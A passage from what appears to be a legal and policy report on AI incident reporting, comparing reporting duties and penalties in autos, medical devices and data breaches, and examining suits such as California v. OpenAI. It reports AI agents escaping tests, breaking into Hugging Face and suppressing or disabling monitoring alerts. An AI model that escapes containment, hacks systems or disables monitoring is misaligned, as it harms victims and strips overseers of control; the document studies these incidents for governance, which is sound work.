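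In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept at least two years of closer supervision. It had reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four more that lacked necessary details. In November it admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It paid another $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to set terms. Prosecutors credited Cruise for cooperating, publishing its internal investigation and parting with the employees responsible.

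The three payments totaled about $2.1 million. Losing the permit cost Cruise far more, but not all of that loss was a penalty for failing to report. The DMV also considered the cars unsafe, and it might have suspended the permit even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day.

It is also unclear how deliberate the omission was. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, yet ten months later Cruise admitted a charge that requires an intent to influence the investigation. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators. On the other hand, a company may admit a charge because a settlement is cheaper than a trial. The California Public Utilities Commission did not need to resolve the question, because under the rules cited in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling*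 (2023), omitting an essential fact is a violation whether or not the company meant to mislead.

The wording of NHTSA's form made the omission easy to prove, because dragging a pedestrian after a crash is plainly a post-crash detail. California's AI law requires so little detail that a developer could leave out an equally important fact and argue that the law never required it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a sample report form that would make this argument harder, because it has separate questions about the AI system's autonomy, the tools it could use, its safeguards, who was affected and what may have contributed to the incident.

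### Ignition switches and tyres

Carmakers must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of determining that one exists. Some GM cars had a faulty ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the air bags. GM's engineers knew for years that the cars could stall, but treated this as an inconvenience to customers rather than a safety defect. By the spring of 2012, some staff knew that the switch could stop the air bags from working, but GM did not begin its recall until February 2014. A compensation fund that GM set up accepted claims for 124 deaths.

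The defect came to light because the parents of a woman who died in 2010 sued. An engineer working for their lawyer took switches apart and found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number.

NHTSA fined GM $35 million in 2014, then the legal maximum and about 0.02% of the company's annual revenue. The following year GM paid $900 million, about 26 times the fine, to settle criminal charges of wire fraud and concealing material facts from NHTSA. The U.S. Department of Justice agreed to defer prosecution for three years. GM dismissed 15 employees, and Congress tripled the maximum fine to $105 million.

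An earlier scandal had already changed what carmakers must report. In 2000, Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres whose treads could peel off at speed, a fault that NHTSA eventually linked to 271 deaths. Ford, which fitted the tyres to its Explorer, had been replacing them in other countries since 1999, but US law didn't require it to tell NHTSA. Later in 2000, Congress passed the TREAD Act, which made manufacturers report foreign recalls and raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations from $925,000 to $15 million.

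The Act also requires large carmakers to send NHTSA "early warning" reports every three months. These cover claims of death and injury, customer complaints and warranty repairs, whether or not the carmaker believes there is a defect. This deals with part of the problem in the GM case, because a company can't withhold an injury claim by classing the fault as an inconvenience.

Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over 11 years. An outside audit exposed the gap in 2014, and Honda blamed data entry errors, faulty computer codes and a misreading of the law. It paid $70 million, half of it for the missing claims, or about $20,000 per claim. A reporting system can therefore fail for a decade without anyone trying to hide a particular incident, and a heavy fine for concealment would not have corrected the faulty codes.

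Wei and Heim write that when NHTSA was unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and answered questions in misleading and confusing language. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the exact problem NHTSA had identified.

### Medical devices

US device makers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. The deadline shortens to five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. For most reports, the 30 days begin when any employee learns of the event.

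Researchers have measured under-reporting more thoroughly for medical device failures than for most other incidents. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Hospitals had no federal duty to report until Congress created one in 1990.

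Manufacturers do much better, partly because they have been legally required to report for longer. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's main database. But many reports are late. In a 2025 BMJ study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days, about 9% took more than six months, and many of the others lacked usable dates. Three companies accounted for more than half of the late reports. The study could not count events that manufacturers never reported.

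The prosecution of EndoVascular Technologies, a Guidant subsidiary, produced a count of the malfunctions it had failed to report. The company sold a device for repairing a weakened artery, and the device's delivery system could get stuck inside the patient. Between 1999 and 2001, the company reported 172 malfunctions to the FDA and left out another 2,628, so the agency heard about only 6% of them. The unreported cases included 12 deaths. An anonymous letter from employees alerted the FDA. In 2003, the company pleaded guilty to ten felonies and paid $92.4 million, and Guidant stopped making the device.

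Olympus paid $85 million in 2018 over missing and late reports about infections linked to its medical scopes, and a former manager also faced charges. Like GM's largest payment, this one came from a criminal case, not a routine fine for a late report. A manufacturer that files late but has no larger scandal is much less likely to pay anything.

### Data breaches

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must tell the data protection authority about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The maximum fine for failing to report is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalize companies that mislead investors about a breach or lack procedures for getting the facts to the people who write the disclosures.

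| Company | Authority and year | Failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Ireland, 2020 | Notice about two days late; poor records | €450,000 |
| Booking.com | Netherlands, 2021 | Notice 22 days late | €475,000 |
| Meta | Ireland, 2024 | Incomplete notice; poor records | €11 million, within a total of €251 million |
| Yahoo (renamed Altaba) | SEC, 2018 | No disclosure to investors for nearly two years | $35 million |
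| First American | SEC, 2021 | Executives not told of a known flaw before the company's public statements | $487,616 |
| Unisys | SEC, 2024 | Described known intrusions as hypothetical risks | $4 million |

Twitter's fine was less than 1% of the maximum. The Irish authority fined Meta €251 million, mostly for failing to design its systems to protect data. Less than 5% of the fine was for problems with Meta's breach notice and records. Yahoo's penalty was unusually large for an SEC breach case. Yahoo's security team learned within days of the breach that Russian hackers had stolen data from hundreds of millions of accounts, but the company told the public only in 2016, after a hacker had offered Yahoo data for sale.

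The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2025. This suggests that a clear, routine duty to report can produce many reports even when the usual penalty for lateness is modest. It doesn't prove that compliance is high, because nobody knows how many breaches went unreported.

Some evidence suggests that breach reporting also protects people. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, without any need to change the size of the fine.

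Two of these cases bear on whose knowledge counts as the company's, a question that California's and New York's AI laws leave open. Twitter's data protection officer heard about the breach on 7 January 2019, and the company notified the Irish authority the next day. The authority ruled that Twitter should have known by 3 January, because another company in the group had the facts by then. First American's executives issued public statements about a security flaw without knowing that their staff had found it months earlier. The SEC penalized the company for having no system that would have brought the executives this information, and did not have to show that they had lied.

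### Who receives reports in other industries

The nine industries Wei and Heim reviewed are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that mandatory reports usually cover severe harm and usually go to a regulator. Systems run by agencies without the power to punish are mostly voluntary and meant for learning. The table lists four of the mandatory systems they reviewed.

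| Reports from | Recipient | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Disclosure; regulatory action |
| Airlines and other aircraft operators | National Transportation Safety Board | Disclosure; investigation without penalties |
| Device makers | FDA | Disclosure; investigation; regulatory action |
| Pesticide makers | Environmental Protection Agency | Disclosure |

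All four systems can release information from the reports to the public or to the people affected, so an outsider who knows about an incident has some chance of checking whether the company reported it. California's AI reports are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to check.

Voluntary reporting has a mixed record, even with protections for those who report. The US rail regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting system, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because they compete fiercely and already hold back technical information.

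Adding reporting duties can also cause problems. At least 45 federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, spread across 22 agencies, sometimes duplicate one another and make the data hard to combine. The overlapping state and EU rules for AI could create the same problems.

### How far the comparison holds for frontier AI

Regulators can count cars and medical devices. They can divide a robotaxi company's crashes by the miles its cars have driven, and NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required the company to report mileage by zip code every 90 days. AI has no standard measure of use like miles driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that raw incident counts don't show whether an AI system is more harmful or just more widely used. A regulator also can't tell whether a developer is reporting suspiciously few incidents without knowing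 how much the developer runs its agents.

This gap would be fairly easy to narrow for agents under test. Anthropic found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. If another developer ran a similar number of comparable tests and reported none, a regulator would have a reason to inspect its transcripts. The law could require developers to report how many runs they carry out and fine those that leave the figure out. A missing figure would be much easier to prove than a hidden incident.

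Robotaxi services such as Cruise, nuclear plants and many medical devices need official permission, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and most companies that hold personal data need no licence to do so. Frontier AI developers in the United States are in a similar position to GM and Yahoo. Without a permit to suspend, a regulator has to rely on fines, and the state fines for AI are closer in size to Twitter's than to GM's.

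When the DMV suspended Cruise, San Franciscans could take another taxi, but suspending an AI model that millions of people and businesses depend on would hurt many who had done nothing wrong. Developers might also doubt that a regulator would ever do it. A threat to stop one kind of activity, such as hacking tests on machines with a route to the internet, would be more believable and would better fit the breakouts of 2026.

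A regulator with such a power would need to separate danger from concealment, which the DMV combined, to avoid discouraging honest reports. It could pause a dangerous activity until the developer had fixed the problem, however the incident came to light, and impose a longer suspension if the developer had concealed the incident.

The most serious difference is that AI has no agreed definition of failure. California's deception category depends on a developer's judgement, while nobody disputes whether an air bag has gone off. But the older industries did not start with clear definitions either. GM's engineers argued over whether stalling was a safety defect, and after the Firestone tire failures, Congress required companies to report raw claims instead of waiting for them to decide whether there was a defect.

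An AI reporting law could follow the model of the crash-reporting order. It could list observable events, such as an agent using someone else's credentials or running commands on a computer outside the test. Developers would have to report an event whenever their agent was active on the affected system shortly before it, regardless of who was at fault.

Even with a clear definition, a regulator would still need investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that aviation's public accident records depend on specialist teams, which AI incident databases don't have. But a regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer companies to watch than NHTSA, which served its order on 108 companies, or the FDA, which deals with thousands of manufacturers. It could inspect every large developer's incident records each year.

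## Lawsuits and prosecutions of companies that kept incidents quiet

A company with no duty to report an incident can still break the law by misleading people about it or leaving them in danger. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is relying on this principle in the state's suit against OpenAI. He filed it on 16 November 2026, after a state official had said the Hugging Face hack fell below the reporting threshold.

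### California v. OpenAI

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. The state accuses them of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested either figure. Even if both are right, OpenAI may have had no duty to tell the public about the other incidents, of which there would be more than 53, and some may have been brief and harmless. The gap would matter more if OpenAI had led people to believe it had disclosed every incident.

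The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, while it was deliberately removing safeguards from models under test and breaking its internal policies.

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. Courts disagree about how to define an unfair practice, though many weigh its harm against its usefulness. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on what it said.

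The ban on fraudulent practices comes closest to covering concealment, but it doesn't cover every omission. In *Daugherty v. American Honda* (2006), a California appeals court held that leaving out a fact is not likely to deceive people if the company had no duty to disclose it and had said nothing to the contrary. So this part of the case may depend more on what OpenAI said about its oversight than on how many incidents it didn't disclose.

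The second claim, public nuisance, doesn't require deception. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The state fears that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

Courts in California have accepted broad nuisance claims. Morgan Lewis' *‘Plastics Recycling Fraud’ and the Continued Expansion of Public Nuisance Claims* (2025) describes a federal judge's decision to let one proceed against a maker of polymers for single-use plastics, citing earlier cases about handguns and opioids. The judge found only that the claim was plausible. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid maker in 2021 because it did not think nuisance law should extend to making and selling lawful products.

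The usual remedy for a nuisance is an order to end it, and OpenAI could argue that there is nothing left to end, since the attack stopped in July and the company has since tightened its safeguards. The state has a fairly good reply. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own finding, published in October, that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

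### Is SB 53 part of the case?

Press accounts of the suit, like the complaint's caption, mention only the unfair competition and nuisance claims. But the suit could still rely on SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices. Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI think that law would probably be used to enforce another California AI statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data but has no enforcement provision. The Attorney General had not tried to enforce AB 2013 when they wrote.

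The allegation that OpenAI ignored its own policies resembles a claim under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If the state used SB 53 to allege a failure to report, it would have to prove that at least one incident met the reporting threshold.

### How the penalty might add up

The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, along with restitution, the surrender of profits and orders to change how OpenAI works. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't define. The table shows the maximum penalty if both defendants were liable for every violation.

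| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| An incident OpenAI did not disclose | 53 | $265,000 |
| A loss of control in testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| An automated action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A Californian who saw a misleading statement (hypothetical) | 1 million | $5 billion |

Courts can calculate penalties by counting the misleading documents a company circulated. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had calculated the penalties this way, at $1,250 per violation.

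A court has to consider how serious, persistent and wilful the violations were, as well as the defendant's assets, so it could impose far less than $2,500 per violation. Of the counts in the table, only one based on the audience for OpenAI's statements would bring the penalty above $170 million, the amount that made reporting cheaper than silence in the earlier example with a 10% chance of discovery. The state would then be punishing OpenAI for what it said about safety, so a developer that had made no such statements might owe no penalty.

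### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out and says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

On 22 November, Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The suit was then less than a week old, and no court had ruled on its claims. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, and OpenAI may ask the judge to dismiss some of the claims before any evidence is heard.

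Two of the state's most damaging facts, the figure of 80 and the agents that disabled monitoring, came from OpenAI itself. A cautious lawyer for another developer might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents at all. But the state also complains about how little OpenAI handed over. If the state wins, it could ask for lower penalties for incidents that OpenAI disclosed promptly, which would give other companies a reason to disclose theirs.

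### Other suits and inquiries

Four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), asks for court orders but no money. Only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties under this law, and private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits may benefit from a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that an organization can meet this test if it diverted staff time to deal with the practice it is suing over.

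Most of the state cases are about harm to ChatGPT's users rather than agents that escape from tests. Boone reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over such harm before California did. The Florida Attorney General, whose suit also names chief executive Sam Altman, alleges that the company disregarded repeated warnings from internal and external experts while assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Florida also opened a criminal investigation in April after reviewing the chat logs of the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). In June, Fortune (2026) reported that several states had jointly subpoenaed OpenAI about user safety.

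The federal government has done less in public. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm to children. The FTC can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so it can use them to uncover incidents that no statute requires companies to report.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

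Negligence law makes a company pay for harm it carelessly caused and, in some cases, for harm it carelessly failed to prevent. Families from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, are testing how far the second kind of liability extends.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June after its systems flagged conversations about violence. Employees discussed telling the police, but the company decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the police only after the shooting. Victims' families have sued OpenAI in British Columbia and California.

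The plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care, that it breached this duty, and that the breach led to their injuries. The duty is probably the hardest part to prove, because the law doesn't normally require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. The best-known American exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. OpenAI had chat logs and a policy rather than a therapist's knowledge of the patient and training in judging danger, but its staff had read the logs and thought them alarming enough to debate calling the police.

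Causation is uncertain too, because nobody can be sure that a warning from OpenAI would have led Canadian police to act differently. They already knew the shooter and had once taken guns from the home and later returned them.

Another California suit may be a better test of the *Tarasoff* argument because the possible victims were easier to identify. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged her former boyfriend for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. According to the complaint, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, a human reviewer restored the account the next day, although his chats named people he was stalking. She says OpenAI warned none of them.

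A duty to warn about a dangerous person is different from a duty to report an AI system's failure, though commentators sometimes describe these cases as failures to report AI incidents. The evidence for warning police or a potential victim about what a user may be planning is that user's private conversations, while a report to a regulator about a system's failure is based mostly on the company's own records. SB 53 would not have required a report about the Tumbler Ridge account, because OpenAI had not lost control of a model and eight deaths are well below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The two duties overlap only if the chatbot itself contributed to the violence, for example by encouraging it.

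The main objection to a duty to warn is that it would turn chatbots into informants. People tell them about violent thoughts, often while looking for help, and might stop if a mistaken flag could bring armed police to the door. Even an accurate system would flag many innocent people because so few users go on to attack anyone. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a monitoring system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, or more than 1,100 for each attacker. Human reviewers could clear many of them, but only by reading their conversations.

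This objection is much weaker when applied to reports of system failures. The Hugging Face attack began in a test that involved no customers, so OpenAI could have described it to an authority without revealing anyone's private messages. A legislature could reasonably reject a general duty to warn about users and still require incident reports.

The Tumbler Ridge suits may also affect how closely companies review the accounts they flag. The strongest evidence against OpenAI is that its employees reviewed the account and discussed calling the police. A company that banned users automatically, without anyone reading their chats, would leave no such evidence.

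### Negligence when the company's own system is at fault

A developer whose agent has put someone in danger has a clearer duty to warn them. American courts generally require a person who has created a danger to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from it, even if they were careful when they created it. The harmful software that one of Anthropic's models published ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. If a company knew about this and did nothing, the owners of those systems could argue that it should have warned them.

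Plaintiffs could recover only for harm that an earlier warning would have avoided. In California, they also face a rule that people generally can't sue a stranger in negligence for purely financial losses. In 2019 the state's highest court applied that rule to local businesses that lost customers after a huge leak from the Aliso Canyon gas storage site, outside Los Angeles. A company that spent a month cleaning up after a rogue agent might face the same difficulty. Negligence claims therefore work best for deaths, injuries and physical damage, which few of the 2026 breakouts are known to have caused.

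### When silence becomes a crime

The Aliso Canyon leak also led to one of the few prosecutions for a late incident report. Southern California Gas discovered the leak on 23 October 2015 but took three days to notify California's emergency office, which now receives AI incident reports under SB 53. In 2016, the company pleaded no contest to a misdemeanor and accepted a settlement worth about $4 million. An appeals court later let residents seek compensation in the criminal case, but only for harm from the three-day delay.

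Five years later, the gas company and its parent agreed to pay up to $1.8 billion to settle residents' claims over the leak as a whole. The penalty for late reporting can therefore be a small part of what a company pays over a serious incident, which is one reason the threat of prosecution may not change its decision about whether to report on time.

When no law requires a company to report an incident, prosecutors usually need evidence of more than silence, such as lying to customers or obstructing an investigation. General Motors faced a fraud charge because it had sold cars while concealing a defect, and Cruise admitted giving a regulator a false record.

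In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and kept the breach secret for a year, even though the FTC was already investigating its security. In 2018, it paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. In 2022, federal prosecutors agreed not to charge the company after it admitted that its staff had failed to tell the FTC. They decided this partly because new managers had investigated and disclosed the breach, and they prosecuted Uber's former security chief instead.

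A company can object to a subpoena and ask a judge to narrow it, so OpenAI's thin response to California's subpoenas is not in itself a crime. OpenAI would be in far more serious trouble if it had deliberately hidden or destroyed records that it had to produce.

### When silence misleads investors

Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public and OpenAI has been preparing to do the same, so investors may soon have more influence over what these companies disclose. The main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, already applies when a private company sells shares. An investor who sues under it must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

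Leaving out information is usually not enough to make a company liable for securities fraud. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission does not violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b), which bans misleading statements, but a half-truth does. For example, a developer that never mentions its test environments has made no statement about them that could mislead investors. If it warns investors that agents "could" escape those environments when it knows that some already have, it has probably told a half-truth.

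In March 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Staff warned in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that the risks it had described earlier had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October, and Alphabet's share price fell. A federal appeals court allowed investors to sue in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing.

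Google had fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had misused the data, so as far as it knew, this was a near miss. The settlement was 350 times the maximum fine for failing to file a report under SB 53. A developer that hides a near miss may therefore lose more money to a shareholder lawsuit than to a state fine, but only if it has said something misleading and the news moves its share price.

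The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, it can be liable simply for leaving out important facts that securities rules required in its registration statement, and investors don't have to prove that it meant to mislead them.

Securities suits are still a poor way to get useful incident reports. Companies can protect themselves by telling investors that their models "have acted, and may again act, in unintended ways", which is true of every large developer and gives engineers no useful information. Current shareholders also bear most of the cost of a settlement, although many may have bought their shares after the concealment ended.

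### Strict liability for developers

Some lawyers want to change general liability law to make AI developers strictly liable, so that a victim would have to prove that an AI system caused the harm but not that its developer was careless. Courts already apply a version of this rule to defective products, and plaintiffs in California are trying to extend it to chatbots. One San Francisco court is coordinating twelve such cases over psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Product liability would probably not cover an attack by a research model that the company never sold.

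*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, argues for treating the training and deployment of the most advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which courts already impose strict liability. It also proposes letting courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, since nobody will be able to collect full compensation after an actual catastrophe.

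Insurers may not be able to cover such a catastrophe either. The nonprofits suing the five developers cite a warning in Anthropic's amended share registration that the harm might exceed what all insurers together could underwrite. Another objection is that a developer might have to pay for harm it had no practical way to prevent, particularly if it had released its model's weights and others had removed the safeguards.

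Strict liability would probably make companies more honest about why an incident happened. Under negligence law, a record of ignored warnings can decide the case. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* reports that jurors in suits against Meta saw internal warnings the company had disregarded, and one jury awarded punitive damages. If a developer had to compensate victims whether or not it had been careless, an honest analysis of the cause would hurt it less in court.

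But strict liability would also give companies a stronger reason to hide that an incident had happened at all. Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage to a business that hasn't noticed. The developer pays $10 million if it reports the damage, but only $1 million on average if it stays silent and has a 10% chance of being discovered. More generally, if victims can recover L and the chance of discovery is p, staying silent saves the developer an average of (1 − p)L in liability.

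Courts could remove this advantage by multiplying damages for concealed incidents by 1/p, which is ten in this example. They could not go much higher, because the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the chance of discovery were below 10%, a multiplier of ten would be too small. Without a heavy extra penalty for concealment, I expect strict liability to produce better reports of incidents that victims already know about, but fewer reports of incidents they don't know about.

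### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill on hacking by AI agents. Existing federal law is poorly suited to such hacking because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended them to. To close this gap, Congress would have to make developers legally responsible for break-ins they did not intend.

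Serious crimes normally require a guilty mind. Congress could address this objection by requiring recklessness, such as continuing a test after a warning that agents had reached the internet, or by making the liability civil. Congress would also have to decide who is responsible when a customer instructs the agent, and protect researchers who have permission to attack a system.

A company can recognize hacking fairly easily, so hacking suits a liability rule. But if a break-in were a crime, reporting it would be close to a confession. American corporations have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so they could not withhold their records on that ground. Still, victims often don't notice these attacks, as Anthropic's cases showed, so a developer could reasonably hope that nobody would find out.

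Criminal liability alone would therefore probably lead companies to conceal more incidents. A safe harbour could reverse this if it spared developers from prosecution when they told the victim and the authorities within a few days, while still making them pay for the damage. It would have to exclude companies that had ignored earlier warnings, because otherwise those companies could keep running dangerous tests and report each break-in afterwards.

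### A "failure to prevent" offence

Slabe has proposed a "failure to prevent" offence for AI. Britain already has several offences of this type. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any director knew about the bribe. Since September 2025, a similar offence has applied to large organizations that fail to prevent fraud, with a defence for those that had reasonable prevention procedures.

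An AI version would avoid the argument over whose knowledge counts as the company's. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have to show that its procedures for containing agents and passing on alerts were reasonable. Its leaders' claim that they did not understand the message board would not matter.

The British offences start from a crime that a person has committed, and an AI agent can't commit one. A legislature would therefore have to list the events that developers must prevent, which again requires the difficult step of defining an incident. "Reasonable procedures" are also hard to specify when the technology changes every few months. Companies might respond by buying compliance manuals that their employees don't read.

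The defence gives a company a reason to monitor its agents and keep good records, because it would need the records in court. This offence is therefore less likely than the other two proposals to discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer confident in its procedures could report an incident without much fear of conviction, but one with weak procedures would have a strong reason to hide it.

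British prosecutors encourage companies to report their own wrongdoing by offering settlements. The Serious Fraud Office said in 2025 that a company that promptly reports itself and cooperates fully can expect an invitation to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, except in unusual cases. The courts had weakened this incentive in 2017, when the engine maker Rolls-Royce received a 50% reduction in its penalty for bribery because of its extraordinary cooperation, although it had not reported itself. A company that can earn the same discount after an investigation begins has less reason to come forward before one does.

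## Personal accountability of executives and directors

A company's executives decide whether to report an incident, but its shareholders pay the fines. Suppose a company would lose $20 million by reporting an incident and $30 million if someone else exposed it, with a 10% chance of exposure. Its chief executive owns 2% of the shares and cares only about their value. Reporting would cost her $400,000, while silence would cost her $60,000 on average. She would report if exposure also brought a company fine above $170 million or a personal fine above $3.4 million. If she owned no shares, a company fine would not affect her directly, although the board might dismiss her.

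A large part of the case for personal liability is that US states threaten AI developers with only relatively small fines. US and British law already have several ways to hold executives and directors to account. They differ mainly in what an enforcer must prove about the person's state of mind, which ranges from deliberate concealment to nothing.

### Nuclear officers who must report

US nuclear law has required individuals to report safety problems since 1974. Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act, codified as *Compliance with safety regulations* (2022), applies to directors and "responsible officers" of companies that build, own, run or supply nuclear facilities. They must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) immediately if they obtain information "reasonably indicating" a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or a breach of the rules on such hazards. The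 only exception is for someone who actually knows that the NRC already has adequate information.

eCFR's *Definitions*, part of the online federal rulebook, defines a responsible officer as the president, a vice-president or anyone else with executive authority over the regulated activity. If an engineer finds a defect, section 206 imposes a personal duty on the engineer's vice-president but not on the engineer.

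Officers must report when they have a reasonable indication of a problem, but they owe a penalty only if they "knowingly and consciously" fail to do so. NRC's *Failure to notify* repeats this standard. eCFR's *Civil penalties* sets the maximum at $372,240 per violation and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. An officer who knowingly failed to report for 90 days could in theory owe about $33.5 million.

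The NRC's Part 21 regulations also require companies to report problems to these officers. A company normally has 60 days from discovery to evaluate a possible defect. It must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days of finishing the evaluation, and the NRC must be notified within two days after that. Leaders who say that nobody told them are therefore saying that their company broke the rules. California's AI law does not require companies to notify a director or officer in this way.

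Part 21 defines discovery as the completion of the documents that first identify a problem, so a company can delay its deadline by delaying the paperwork. An AI law should avoid this weakness. The OpenAI team that saw agents on the internet in May might not have triggered a deadline at all under Part 21's definition.

The NRC does not appear to have fined anyone under section 206 in any well-known case. It more often bars people from nuclear work. The NRC revised its enforcement policy in February 2026. In an older version, it said it would normally act against people without an NRC licence only for deliberate misconduct, and that bans would not normally exceed five years. In 2020 it issued a five-year ban to a former vice-president of the Tennessee Valley Authority over a breach of the rule against retaliating against employees who raise safety concerns. A licensing board suspended the ban's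 immediate effect, and the commissioners were still reviewing it at the end of that year. The NRC also barred the director of Reed College's research reactor for three years.

An AI law could require any director or officer with authority over training, testing or release to report a critical safety incident once they learn of facts that reasonably indicate one. A ban on serving as a director or officer would probably worry a well-paid executive more than most fines.

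### Prison for not reporting

Makers, importers and distributors of consumer products must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about defects that could create a substantial hazard. This duty also applies to their directors, officers and agents, and a knowing and wilful failure to report is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

Charley Loh and Simon Chu were the first executives to go to trial for failing to report a dangerous product to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). They were part-owners and senior executives of Gree USA, which imported dehumidifiers from China. By September 2012, they had received multiple reports of fires and defects and knew they had to tell the CPSC, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. They did not tell the agency for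 at least six months and kept selling the dehumidifiers. Recall notices later linked the manufacturer's machines to more than 450 reported fires.

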